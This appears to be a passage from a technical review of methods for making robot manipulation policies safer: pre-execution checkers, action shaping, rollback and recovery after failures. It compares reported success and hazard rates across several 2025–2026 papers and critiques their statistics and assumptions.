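All the candidates begin with the same four frozen actions, so choosing among them cannot prevent an accident in the next 200 milliseconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time. The method also steers new chunks towards the old one, so the candidates will probably be more alike than independent samples, leaving the checker less variety to choose from.

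### Changing the policy's output

Some methods change the policy's proposed actions instead of ranking its samples. This can be quick, but it usually requires more knowledge of the scene.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, enforce rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A rule might require a robot to reach a charger within 60 steps and never enter the bedroom. Their method is for policies that choose from a short list of moves, such as going forward 20 centimetres or turning 30 degrees. It removes every move that would make the rule impossible to satisfy and rescales the probabilities of the others:

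π*(a) = π(a) / (total probability of the permitted moves), if a is permitted, and 0 otherwise

If the policy gives "forward" a probability of 60%, "left" 30% and "right" 10%, and going forward would break the rule, left rises to 75% and right to 25%. Resampling until a perfect checker accepted a move would give the same probabilities.

Looking one step ahead is enough to keep a robot out of the bedroom, but not to ensure that it reaches the charger on time. For each possible move, the system therefore simulates the remaining time using a second policy whose only aim is to satisfy the rule. It permits the move if that policy would succeed.

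In simulated houses, three policies searched for a laptop under a rule that they must visit three places within 180 steps and avoid the forbidden areas. Without the method, the policies had no information about the rule and never satisfied it. With the method, they satisfied it in all 200 runs of every setup. One policy's success rate at finding the laptop fell from 100% to 99.0% or 95.5%, depending on the second policy. The rate for SPOC, which had learned only by imitation, fell from 81.5% to 71.5% or 59.0%. Imitation-trained policies tend to perform poorly in situations that their demonstrations didn't cover, and changing their actions can lead them into such situations.

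The perfect record follows from a proof that assumes a static scene and an exact model of how the robot moves. Those assumptions would fail if a person walked through the house or a wheel slipped on a wet floor. The system also needs a map of the walls and large furniture, as well as the location of every area named in the rule.

An arm's movements are continuous, so a system can't list them all and remove the bad ones. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) rank sampled chunks of actions instead. Their checker predicts which event will follow each chunk, such as a drawer opening or a light coming on, and favours the chunk that brings the robot closest to completing its instruction. The system can also adjust the chosen chunk to keep the arm out of a forbidden region, but this requires the region's location and a learned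 model that predicts how the chunk will move the robot.

AEGIS, a 2025 system, adds a control-barrier layer to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The layer limits how quickly the robot's safety margin can shrink. If the policy moves the gripper towards a laptop too fast, such a layer can slow its approach without changing any sideways movement.

The calculation takes little time, but the layer needs the positions of the obstacles and of every part of the arm, including whatever it is holding. If the system measures distance only to the gripper, a glass sticking out below it may hit a laptop. The layer must also distinguish the objects to avoid from those the robot has to approach, such as a cup it is supposed to pick up.

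### Moving an action back into a learned safe set

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) train a network to estimate where a policy can succeed. The network scores each situation and proposed action on whether the target object is in view, how similar it looks to the training images, and how well the gripper is placed to grasp it. A second network learns how much weight to give each criterion, since the hand blocks the camera's view during a grasp.

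The safety estimate Q is the lowest combined score that the system expects from that point to the end of the task. If Q is negative, the system repeatedly changes the action a:

a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖

Here ∇Q is the direction in which changing the action raises Q fastest. Each step moves the action a fixed distance in that direction. The steps stop when Q is no longer negative or after ten steps.

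Ahmed and Begum use examples of failure to learn where the policy fails. Because collecting these on a real arm is risky, they build a visual copy of the scene from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They run about 500 disturbed attempts in this copy, and about 40% fail.

A learned barrier function distinguished safe from unsafe states almost as well as TAIL-Safe did, but following its slope corrected only 6.9% of unsafe actions, by the paper's own measure, because its estimate was nearly flat over most of the unsafe region. Ahmed and Begum therefore train Q to peak at demonstrated actions and fall off steadily around them, which gives the system a clear direction to follow.

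TAIL-Safe was tested on a physical arm that picked up sweets or moved an object into a bowl, with the objects shifted by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. The success rate rose from 20–25% to 100% on both tasks, in 50 trials per condition. The baseline figures contain a small error, since 25% of 50 trials is 12.5, but this hardly matters given the size of the gain. Even with no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

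The result also depends on conditions close to those in training, because larger shifts make the estimates unreliable. The method works only with policies that always give the same action in the same situation. The visual copy doesn't fully capture physical contact, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

The calculation takes 2.8 milliseconds, but the system updates its information about the objects only ten times a second. At 20 actions a second, the robot can execute two actions based on the same information. This is fine for a sweet on a table, but a rolling glass could move noticeably between updates.

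### REACH

*REACH* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while a diffusion policy is still generating a chunk of actions. Its error detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learns from the same data as the policy, so it reconstructs familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the system treats the recent behaviour as a mistake.

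REACH then turns the failed action into a negative prompt, a technique from image generation. Users of an image generator can list things to leave out, and the software steers each denoising pass away from them. REACH steers away from the failed action in the same way, so the next sample is less likely to repeat it than with ordinary resampling.

REACH also has a retreat manoeuvre that moves the robot back so it can try again. The supplement to the paper, *Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies*, reports that REACH made about three times as many repeated attempts as the original policy at the hardest points of a task. On a physical robot, success rose from 23% to 35% for opening a drawer and from 28% to 38% for folding clothes. Without the error detector, the success rates were 26% and 31%, so most of the gain depended on detecting mistakes.

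According to the supplement, the method fundamentally assumes that the environment is reversible. A drawer that the robot failed to open is still closed, and the robot can unfold a badly folded shirt, so repeated attempts take little more than time. But a failed attempt with a full glass may make another attempt impossible. Detecting bad samples early can prevent the irreversible step, according to the supplement, but this works only if the detector recognises the danger beforehand. The detector is trained to recognise unfamiliar situations, so it may not catch a robot about to drop a glass in a familiar one.

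### Success rates and harm

Most of these experiments measure task success but not hazards, so a checker can score better while causing more harm. For example, a robot without a checker might make 100 attempts to deliver a glass, succeeding 45 times, missing the glass harmlessly 53 times and breaking it twice. With a checker that favours confident grasps, it might succeed 67 times, miss harmlessly 28 times and break the glass five times.

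The physical results for HDH and DIVER measure only success, so they could not reveal such a change. The operator in the HDH trials also recorded when somebody had to intervene, which could have served as a rough measure of danger. Hsieh and colleagues counted these interventions as failures when training the checker and did not report them separately.

TAIL-Safe has the same limitation. Its three criteria concern the object the robot is supposed to grasp, so an action that keeps a sweet in view and lines up the gripper correctly could score well even if the robot's elbow knocked a glass off the table.

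Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. They tested TeV on a physical robot that put a bottle in a bag, carried a cup of water and poured water from one cup into another, with 30 trials for each task and method. The average completion score, which gives credit for finished steps, rose from 60.7 to 69.3 for the bottle, from 79.8 to 88.3 for the cup and from 40.5 to 68.0 for pouring. The arm also moved less jerkily. They describe dropped bottles and spilled water with the other methods and link the smoother motion to fewer spills, but they report completion scores, not the number of spills.

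Counting harm directly would also require more trials. If a robot breaks nothing in 150 attempts, its true breakage rate could still be as high as about 2%. Showing that a checker reduces breakages from 2% to 1% would take thousands of attempts.

Checkers would still be unreliable with a better measure. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 checkers and compares how readily each one gives a judgment with how much that judgment reveals about the task. It finds that the easier judgments are to obtain and the more often they are made, the less they can be trusted. People are the most direct judges of whether a robot has done what somebody wanted, but they are too slow and expensive to check every action chunk. Formal rules are easy to apply, but they can offer guarantees only if the system measures the scene correctly. Learned checkers can score every action, but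 may fail in situations unlike their training data.

The easiest warning signals to obtain come from the policy itself, such as how much its samples disagree. Wan and colleagues warn that these signals reflect the model more than the task. For example, Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a policy and used disagreement among them as a warning, but it detected unsafe states barely better than chance because the copies often produced the same wrong action.

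## Simulation experiments on rollback after execution

Checks before execution miss some bad actions, so a robot also needs a way to recover after carrying one out. Most experiments on such recovery take place in simulation. Lou and colleagues counted hazards as well as completed tasks when they tested SafeLoop, which moves a robot's arm back to a stored position.

### Forecasting a hazard

Moving the arm back doesn't repair anything, so SafeLoop has to act before the damage happens. Lou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hazard. In a body hazard, the arm collides with something, gets stuck or moves out of control. In an object hazard, the robot drops or topples an object, or disturbs one that has nothing to do with the task. For each kind, a network learns to predict two numbers, whose correct values in training are:

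p = 1 if a hazard occurs within the next τ steps, and 0 otherwise

Δ = min(steps until the hazard, τ) / τ

If τ were 40, a collision ten steps away would give p = 1 and Δ = 0.25. If no hazard is ahead, Δ is 1. At run time, the network estimates p as a probability, and Δ indicates how much time is left to respond.

The network's inputs are the last three camera frames, the joint angles, the instruction and the action the policy is about to execute. It needs several frames because a single one doesn't show how fast the arm is approaching an obstacle. When the network received only the latest frame, the π0 policy completed 43.7% of its attempts under SafeLoop, and when it received no images, the policy completed 42.7%. Without any safety system, the policy completed 59.4%. Rolling back on poor forecasts therefore led to fewer completed attempts than never rolling back, although it still reduced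 hazards somewhat.

### Continuing, saving or retreating

Every 20 steps, or about once a second, a much smaller network reads the recent forecasts and joint angles. It then lets the policy continue, saves the current joint angles as a checkpoint, or triggers a rollback.

This second network learned by trial and error in simulation. Its reward rose when the robot completed tasks and fell when the robot caused hazards or the network intervened needlessly. To give the network a reasonable start, Lou and colleagues first had it imitate a simple rule: roll back when the forecast risk is high, save a checkpoint when it is low, and otherwise continue. They gradually phased out the imitation during training.

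Some accidents take less than the one second between decisions. A glass that slides off a counter 80 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. If the forecast first shows the danger just after a decision, the glass may break before the next decision.

Each checkpoint contains the joint angles and the risk predicted when the system saved them. The system rolls back to the lowest-risk checkpoint among those the paper calls mature, which presumably means old enough, but an illustration in the paper shows a return to the latest checkpoint. The latest checkpoint preserves the most progress but may still be close to the danger, while the lowest-risk one may be much further back. The system must wait between rollbacks and has a limited number per attempt, so the robot can't go back and forth forever.

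### Why resampling in place left more hazards

Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop on 24 LIBERO tasks with 16 random seeds each, or 384 attempts per method. These are the results for π0:

| Method | Attempts with an object hazard | Attempts with a body hazard | Hazards per 1,000 steps | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 30.2% | 20.8% | 1.21 | 59.4% |
| Resampling in place | 13.5% | 16.6% | 0.53 | 60.4% |
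| Rollback by the simple rule | 8.9% | 7.3% | 0.25 | 58.3% |
| SafeLoop | 6.8% | 5.2% | 0.22 | 59.6% |

Resampling removed more than half of the object hazards but only a fifth of the body hazards. This makes sense if object hazards depend more on the next movement and body hazards more on where the arm already is. With a resampled action, the robot may approach a cup more gently, but resampling does little for an arm that is already wedged, like the gripper in the earlier example. Rollback first moves the arm out of that position.

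The simple rule did almost as well as the trained network. A body hazard occurred in 28 attempts with the rule and 20 with the network, so most of the safety gain came from the forecasts and the rollback itself rather than from learning when to use them.

Success hardly changed, although about 90 fewer attempts contained an object hazard. Avoiding a hazard seems to have rarely turned a failed attempt into a successful one. Lou and colleagues explain that SafeLoop doesn't make the policy better at the task, so failures unrelated to hazards remain. The results were similar with two other policies. Body hazards fell from 22.9% to 5.7% of attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, and from 8.3% to 3.6% with π0.5.

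In another test, halting the robot as soon as the system detected risk reduced success to nearly zero. The system must therefore have raised an alarm in almost every attempt, including most of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Rollback makes such frequent alarms tolerable because the policy can continue afterwards.

### A detector inside the policy

SafeLoop monitors the robot from outside, whereas *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an action. Plots of these activations for ten LIBERO tasks showed that those from failed attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region. In one attempt, the activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

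SAFE is a small network that turns the activations into a failure score. It learns only from whether each attempt succeeded, so nobody has to mark when each failure began. The researchers set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction. They record the score throughout a set of successful attempts and choose a threshold for each time step so that a given share of the attempts, such as 95%, stays below it throughout. If new attempts resemble the recorded ones, no more than about 5% of successful attempts will set off a false alarm. The method doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

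Gu and colleagues measured how often a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one; guessing would give 50%. Two versions of SAFE averaged 81% and 82% on tasks from their training data, and 77% and 78% on tasks outside it. Methods that used the policy's uncertainty about its own action tokens scored between 48% and 62%, so they were often little better than guessing.

SAFE only raises an alarm, so Lou and colleagues added a response to compare it with SafeLoop. With backtracking as the response, 4.4% of π0's attempts contained a body hazard, 9.9% contained an object hazard, and 58.0% succeeded. SAFE had fewer body hazards than SafeLoop (17 attempts compared with 20) but more object hazards (38 compared with 26), though chance could explain either difference. SAFE's score often rose only after the robot had dropped something. This fits its training, because SAFE learned to recognize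 signs that a task will fail, such as a drop, but not to predict the drop itself.

The comparison may also slightly favour SafeLoop. Lou and colleagues say that SAFE's backtracking uses extra steps and can make an attempt run out of time, whereas their own rollbacks don't count towards the step limit.

### SafeLoop on physical arms

Lou and colleagues also tested SafeLoop on a pair of physical arms, which folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 attempts at each task. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the success rate stayed about the same. The network that chooses when to retreat came straight from simulation, which was possible because its only inputs, joint angles and risk estimates, mean the same on a real robot.

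The forecasting network needed retraining on hand-labelled real images. According to Lou and colleagues, each new type of hazard requires its own labelled examples. For a kitchen robot, somebody might have to record many spills and broken glasses before the system could forecast them.

The trials are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about permanent damage, because a robot that drops a toy or crumples a cloth can usually try again. Each task also had only 25 attempts, so a single hazard changes the rate by four percentage points.

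### Retracing the arm's path

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) uses a simpler form of rollback, without stored checkpoints or path planning. As in SAFE, a small network reads the frozen policy's activations and estimates the probability that the attempt will fail. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system pauses the policy, plays the arm's recent motion in reverse and then lets the policy try again. The network adds less than 1% to the policy's parameter count.

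The system records how far the arm actually moved, because this can differ from what the policy commanded. Suppose the robot has grasped a glass on the counter and the policy commands a lift of 10 centimetres, but a shelf stops the arm after 6. Reversing the command would lower the arm 10 centimetres and press the glass against the counter. Reversing the achieved motion lowers the arm 6 centimetres, to about where it started.

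The gripper's commands also run in reverse, so the gripper opens again if the robot goes back past the moment it grasped something. Ideally, this sets the glass down where it came from. But the reversed arm motion is only approximate, and Landeg and Tambe warn that contact on the way back may move objects further. If the glass has slipped in the gripper, it may be too high when the gripper opens, or it may hit the counter before then.

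They tested the system, called Backtrack, on three policies. Each made 2,500 attempts with Backtrack and 2,500 without on LIBERO-Long, the suite of ten long tasks also known as LIBERO-10:

| Policy | Success alone | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures, LIBERO-Long | Reduction in failures, all four suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19.0% | 20.3% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30.3% | 26.2% |
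| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48.2% | 19.6% |

Extra time alone doesn't explain these gains. Landeg and Tambe doubled the usual step limit for every method and counted each retreat against it. Without Backtrack, doubling the limit raised success by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, so most attempts that had failed within the usual limit still failed with more time. For π0.5, however, Backtrack added only 1.6 points, less than the extra time did.

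The π0.5 result is also the least certain. The researchers chose each policy's settings using three of the five random seeds. On the other two, the gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST were as large as before, but π0.5 gained only 0.7 points, or about 16% fewer failures.

SmolVLA also improved on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks with a different robot. It succeeded 72.3% of the time without Backtrack, and all twelve settings tested raised this by 2.4 to 5.2 points.

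### When false alarms outweigh rescues

A retreat can rescue an attempt that was going to fail, but it can also ruin one that was going to succeed. Let F be the share of attempts that fail without the system and S the share that succeed. If the system rescues a fraction c of the failures and ruins a fraction b of the successes, then:

net change in success = cF − bS

The system therefore helps only if b/c is smaller than F/S. Suppose it rescues a quarter of failures and ruins one success in a hundred. SmolVLA fails 39% of the time on LIBERO-Long, so it would gain 0.25 × 39 − 0.01 × 61, or about 9.1 percentage points. On LIBERO-Object, a suite of short tasks, π0.5 fails only 0.8% of the time. The same system would gain it 0.2 points from rescued failures but lose it almost 1 point from ruined successes, lowering its success rate by about 0.8 points.

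As policies improve, the system can ruin a smaller share of their successes before it lowers the overall success rate. If it rescues a quarter of failures, it breaks even when it ruins 16% of SmolVLA's successes on LIBERO-Long, but only 0.2% of π0.5's on LIBERO-Object. In the actual tests on LIBERO-Object, the three policies' success rates changed by between −0.2 and +0.2 points.

The published gains are net effects, so they don't show how often Backtrack ruined a good attempt. SmolVLA's 7.4-point gain could mean that Backtrack rescued 19% of failures and ruined nothing, or that it rescued 30% of failures and ruined 7% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The difference matters for a robot that handles glasses, because in the second case the safety system itself regularly causes failures.

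The threshold affects both c and b. Landeg and Tambe tested π0.5's detector on 2,772 recorded attempts, of which 135 had failed. At a threshold of 0.99, it flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes, or about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones. At 0.90, it flagged 96% and 6.1%, or about 130 correct alarms and 161 false ones. Lowering the threshold caught another 22 failures but added 108 false alarms.

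One setting clearly reduced success. At the 0.90 threshold, the researchers let π0.5 retreat for 50 to 150 steps, until the predicted risk had fallen. Success on LIBERO-Long dropped from 94.7% to 92.8%, or 48 fewer successes in 2,500 attempts. With the same threshold but a fixed retreat of 50 steps, success rose by 0.8 points.

Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats after frequent alarms used up too much time. This is plausible because the system allows three retreats per attempt, which could take 450 of the 1,040 steps, and the policy might need about as long again to repeat the undone motion. The researchers note, however, that their experiment doesn't separate the effect of lost time from the effects of when and where the robot retreated.

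The best setting also varied between policies. For π0-FAST, a threshold of 0.90 was the best of four when retreats lasted 25 to 100 steps but the worst when they lasted 50 to 150. A developer would have to retune the system for each policy, and probably whenever a policy improved.

### Starting from a failure

In these experiments, the policy has to make a mistake on its own before recovery can be tested, and the researchers measure the outcome of the whole attempt. *LIBERO-RECOVER* tests recovery more directly by starting each test from the scene as a failure left it. Its 2,178 failures came from six policies on 130 LIBERO tasks. A vision-language model found the moment of failure in each video and proposed a difficulty level, which human reviewers then checked.

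The easiest failures, such as a missed grasp that leaves the object in place, need only another try. At the second level, an object has moved a little and the robot must adapt its grasp. At the third, the robot must restore the object before continuing, for example by retrieving a bowl that it pushed away. At the fourth, the robot must first clear an obstacle that is not part of the task.

This is how often each policy completed the task, averaged equally over the benchmark's four groups of tasks:

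| Policy | Retry | Adapt the action | Restore the object | Clear an obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| π0 | 47% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| π0-FAST | 40% | 23% | 16% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30% | 26% | 15% | 1% |
| Wan2-Policy | 18% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

The general pattern is clear, but the exact figures may be unreliable. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical published rates, to a tenth of a percentage point, in six of the sixteen categories where neither is zero or where both could easily differ. These matches are hard to explain by chance and may be due to a copying error.

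Even a simple retry succeeded less than half the time, although OpenVLA-OFT completes 97% of ordinary LIBERO tasks. The videos show why. In one, the robot misses a bowl and then carries its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl. In another, a bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle, and the robot keeps pushing against the bowl as it reaches for the bottle.

Moving the arm back could help with many failures of the first kind, since the objects are still in place and the policy mainly needs to approach them again. It can't retrieve the bowl or clear the path to the bottle. Those failures require actions that the original task didn't, and all six policies did worst on them.

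Recovery also became less likely when policies executed longer action chunks. Success fell in all four task groups as the number of actions between observations rose from 4 to 32. At 20 actions a second, a robot with the longest chunks acts for 1.6 seconds without a new observation, which is long enough to carry an empty gripper most of the way to the plate. Shorter chunks let it detect the mistake sooner, but they leave less time for the policy and any checker to compute. With four-action chunks, the robot needs a new one every 0.2 seconds.

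Training on demonstrated recoveries raised recovery rates only slightly. Four people demonstrated 3,184 recoveries by remote control, and the researchers trained two policies, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, on these together with the ordinary demonstrations. GR00T N1.5's average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. In the paper's text, OpenVLA-OFT's rate rises from 20.8% to 25.4%, but the paper's results for the four groups average 23.0% before this training, so the gain was about 2.4 points. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, GR00T N1.5 gained 0.7 points and OpenVLA-OFT lost 0.5.

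Images from before the failure raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate to 26.8%, slightly more than the demonstrations did. This is a reason to keep some of a robot's memory after a rollback, because the policy can compare the present scene with how it looked before the failure.

The benchmark counts a state as a failure only if some policy could still complete the task from it, so the tests would never include a robot that had broken the only glass. The reported recovery rates cover only recoverable failures, and the rate over all failures could be much lower. If 20% of a policy's failures are permanent and it recovers from 25% of the rest, it recovers from only 20% of all its failures.

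### Moving towards a familiar state

A robot can recover by retracing its path or by moving towards a state that its policy can handle, which may lie ahead of the robot.

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses very small corrections. Its system draws two action chunks from the policy using different random numbers and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement is unusually high at two consecutive decisions, the system finds the most similar image in successful demonstrations of the same task. It then moves the arm for one control step towards the robot's pose in that image, with a small adjustment for differences between the scenes, and returns control to the policy.

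On LIBERO-Plus, the version of LIBERO with altered conditions, this raised the success rates of three policies by 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points. The gains were by far the largest, at 16.7 to 21.4 points, when the robot started in an unusual position. Two of the policies did very slightly worse when the lighting was changed. Moving towards the demonstrated pose, without the adjustment, accounted for most of the improvement. As with SafeLoop, correcting the arm's position seems to matter most.

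With one of the policies, the system intervened in 78% to 100% of failed attempts, depending on what the researchers had altered, but also in 9% to 43% of successful ones. This many false alarms could easily cancel the benefit in the formula for Backtrack, but here each one wastes only a single step, so it rarely ruins a good attempt. The more serious weakness is that the system doesn't intervene when both samples contain the same mistake, such as reaching for the wrong object.

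Chen and colleagues also ran 320 trials on a physical arm. On three short tasks, one policy's successes rose from 46 to 53 out of 60 and the other's from 53 to 57. These increases are in the same direction as the simulation results, but either could be due to chance. Both policies also completed more stages of a longer task involving a spoon.

In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to produce the corrections. They took successful simulated motions, shifted or rotated the arm at some point so that the task failed, and searched for a movement that would have rescued the task. They kept a correction only if the task succeeded when replayed with it. They then trained a model with seven billion parameters on the resulting examples, which numbered about 131,000. Every ten steps, the model checks the robot and moves the arm if it detects a problem.

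On three tasks with cubes, the success rate rose from 14.7% to 37.3% for OpenVLA, from 90.7% to 98.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 78.7% to 82.7% for π0-FAST. Each figure comes from 75 attempts, so the last two gains are six and three more successes. The weakest policy improved most, perhaps because it often froze and needed only a push. Lin and colleagues say their method corrects the arm's motion but not errors involving objects, which were hardest for policies in *LIBERO-RECOVER*.

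*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that generates an image of the near future and then actions to reach it. After something goes wrong, the scene is unfamiliar and the policy tends to generate a poor image. The policy therefore generates a series of 12 images before the robot starts to move. If the attempt goes off course, a selector picks one of these images as the policy's new goal.

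The method was tested in 480 simulated attempts in which the gripper or an object was shifted, or an object was laid on its side. The policy alone succeeded 56.3% of the time. The new method raised this to 74.0% when the system was given the exact moment of the disturbance, but only to 64.4% when it had to detect the disturbance from the robot's own movements, so more than half of the gain depended on perfect timing. Aiming for images that the robot had actually seen earlier in the attempt gave 62.3%. This is the closest of these comparisons to rollback, and it suggests that a robot often does better to find a new way forward.

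On a physical robot, the method succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials with similar disturbances, more than the policy alone. Like *LIBERO-RECOVER*, these experiments exclude irreversible failures. Shin and colleagues excluded physical damage, objects that had left the workspace, and instructions the robot could no longer carry out.

### What simulation hides

A simulator can return a robot arm to an earlier state instantly, but a physical robot has to move it there. Landeg and Tambe compared the two methods in a separate set of Meta-World tests. SmolVLA succeeded 70.6% of the time alone, 73.4% when it had to retrace its motion and 76.3% when the simulator placed the arm directly in its earlier state. Direct placement therefore appeared to raise the success rate about twice as much as retracing. It returned the arm more precisely, took no time and couldn't knock anything over on the way, but the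 experiment doesn't show which of these advantages mattered most.

Lou and colleagues don't report how often the simulated version of SafeLoop fell back on restoring the simulator's saved state. The simulated results are a fair test of rollback only if this was rare, because otherwise some of the avoided hazards came from a form of rollback that doesn't exist outside a simulator. The physical trials had no such option, so they are better evidence that retreating can prevent hazards, despite their small number.

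Simulated objects also survive accidents that could ruin real ones. A cup in LIBERO can fall over or off the table, but it can't shatter, and it has no water in it to spill. After a drop, the robot may be able to pick it up and finish the task. Success rates in such simulations overstate the value of trying again, because a drop that only delays the simulated robot might end the task in a kitchen.

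The main results, except SafeLoop's, measure only task success, as do most of those for checkers. Backtrack could rescue an attempt by opening the gripper a few centimetres above the counter and picking the cup up again, which would count as a success in LIBERO.

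## Experiments on physical robots

No program can directly reset a physical robot's surroundings to an earlier state, so every recovery starts from the state of the scene after the mistake.

### Policies without a recovery method

Policies without a recovery method rarely recover from errors. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on the SO-101, a cheap open-source arm with loose joints and imprecise motors. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task, then attempted each of four tasks 20 times: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder.

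| Policy | Successes in 80 attempts | Chances to recover | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 26 | 31 | 1 | 3% |
| ACT | 27 | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 39 | 8 | 21% |
| π0.5 | 45 | 26 | 8 | 31% |

The counts are too small to rank the two better policies. With 8 recoveries in 26 chances, π0.5's true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 50%. The policies also recovered far more often when packing snacks (11 of 62 chances) than when sorting blocks (1 of 39).

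The published rates may also be too high. Yu and Qiu define a chance to recover as any failure during an attempt, but ACT failed 53 attempts and had only 31 chances, so many failures must be missing from the count. If every failed attempt counted as a failure to recover, the four rates would be roughly 2% to 19%.

In 52 of its 53 failed attempts, ACT, a policy without language pretraining, carried on as though a failed step had worked, for example by making the transport motion after failing to grasp the object. π0.5 did this in 16 of 35 failed attempts. The simulated robots in *LIBERO-RECOVER* made the same mistake when they moved an empty gripper to the plate.

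### An alarm based on changed plans

*Rewind-IL* adds an alarm and a set of checkpoints to a frozen ACT policy. The policy predicts a new action chunk at every time step, 30 times a second, so successive chunks overlap and it predicts each future moment many times. The software averages these predictions to smooth the motion. The alarm score, called TIDE, compares the newest chunk with the averaged plan from one step earlier:

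TIDE = average of (earlier plan − new chunk)², over all joints and the time steps that both cover

Suppose a glass slips out of the gripper while the robot is lifting it to carry it to the table. If the policy responds to the empty gripper, its new chunk may reach back down, which differs from the earlier plan and makes TIDE rise sharply. If the policy doesn't respond, the new chunk still matches the earlier plan and no alarm sounds. Any alarm comes after the glass has slipped, so it can start a recovery but can't prevent the drop.

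The threshold comes from split conformal prediction, the same family of methods that SAFE uses. The system collects n scores from successful runs, sorts them and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold, where:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, k is 95. A new normal score from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, but only if conditions stay the same, and a new lamp or a worn gripper could change them.

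*Rewind-IL* sets α to 0.001 and pools the scores from every frame of ten successful runs. Its guarantee therefore covers the false-alarm rate per frame, whereas SAFE's threshold limits the share of successful attempts that contain a false alarm. A 30-second attempt has 900 frames, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 59% of successful attempts would contain at least one.

The measured rate was far lower, at about 2% of successful attempts, probably because high scores come in short bursts within a few attempts. But the theory does not guarantee a rate this low. With α at 0.05, the detector was hardly better than guessing, because normal transitions between the steps of a task set it off.

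TIDE detected every failure on five of six physical tasks and half of the failures on the sixth, towel folding. These results are good, but each task probably included fewer than ten failures, and any alarm during a failed attempt counted as a detection, however late it came.

The comparison with other detectors is less certain. One of them, RND, flags observations that look unlike those in successful runs. On a task with a pencil and a notebook, it caught every failure but also raised a false alarm in 93% of successful attempts, while TIDE raised none. On a task with drawers and a hammer, an earlier version of *Rewind-IL* reported a perfect score for RND, but the revised version reports 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The earlier version also reported an overall average of 59% for RND, although its figures for the six tasks average about 81%.

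### Choosing where to return

Rewind-IL chooses its checkpoints before the robot starts work. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, processes videos of the demonstrations and selects moments from which the robot could sensibly resume, such as just after it has grasped an object. The policy's image encoder then converts each moment into a vector.

During an attempt, the system compares the current observation with every checkpoint. Similarity to a checkpoint rises as the robot approaches it and falls as the robot moves on. Once the similarity has not improved for more than 30 steps, or about a second, the system treats that checkpoint as passed. It also stores the action from when the similarity was highest.

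Each action is a set of target joint angles, so the robot can return to the checkpoint by executing the stored action again. The system then deletes the leftover plan and restarts the policy. In the physical trials, the arms moved straight back, which was safe because nothing stood in the way. In a cluttered kitchen, the system would need to use a motion planner or retrace the arms' path.

The choice of checkpoint also depends on how the scene looks now. If somebody reopens a drawer that the robot has closed, the scene looks more like an earlier checkpoint, so the system can return to it. But the system does not check that the objects are in a suitable state before the robot moves back, and *Rewind-IL* leaves this to future work.

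The trials used two arms and six tasks. These are the numbers of successes in 20 attempts per task and condition:

| Task | ACT alone | With Rewind-IL | ACT alone, disturbed | With Rewind-IL, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and box | 16 | 18 | 3 | 17 |
| Pencil and notebook | 14 | 17 | 5 | 16 |
| Box and wrench | 13 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Drawers and hammer | 11 | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Toolbox and knife | 14 | 18 | 3 | 17 |
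| Folding a towel | 12 | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Average success rate | 66.7% | 80.0% | 18.3% | 76.7% |

Without disturbances, Rewind-IL added between one and four successes per task. Over all six tasks, successes rose from 80 to 96 out of 120, an increase unlikely to be due to chance alone. The gain was much larger under disturbances, where successes rose from 22 to 92.

In the disturbed trials, a person interfered until part of the task had visibly failed, for example by nudging objects or reopening closed drawers, and then stopped. The robot could undo either disturbance by repeating a step it already knew, and *Rewind-IL* describes no irreversible disturbances. The 76.7% therefore measures how well the robot detects that it must repeat a step and returns to a suitable place to do so. It is not evidence about disturbances that spill or break something.

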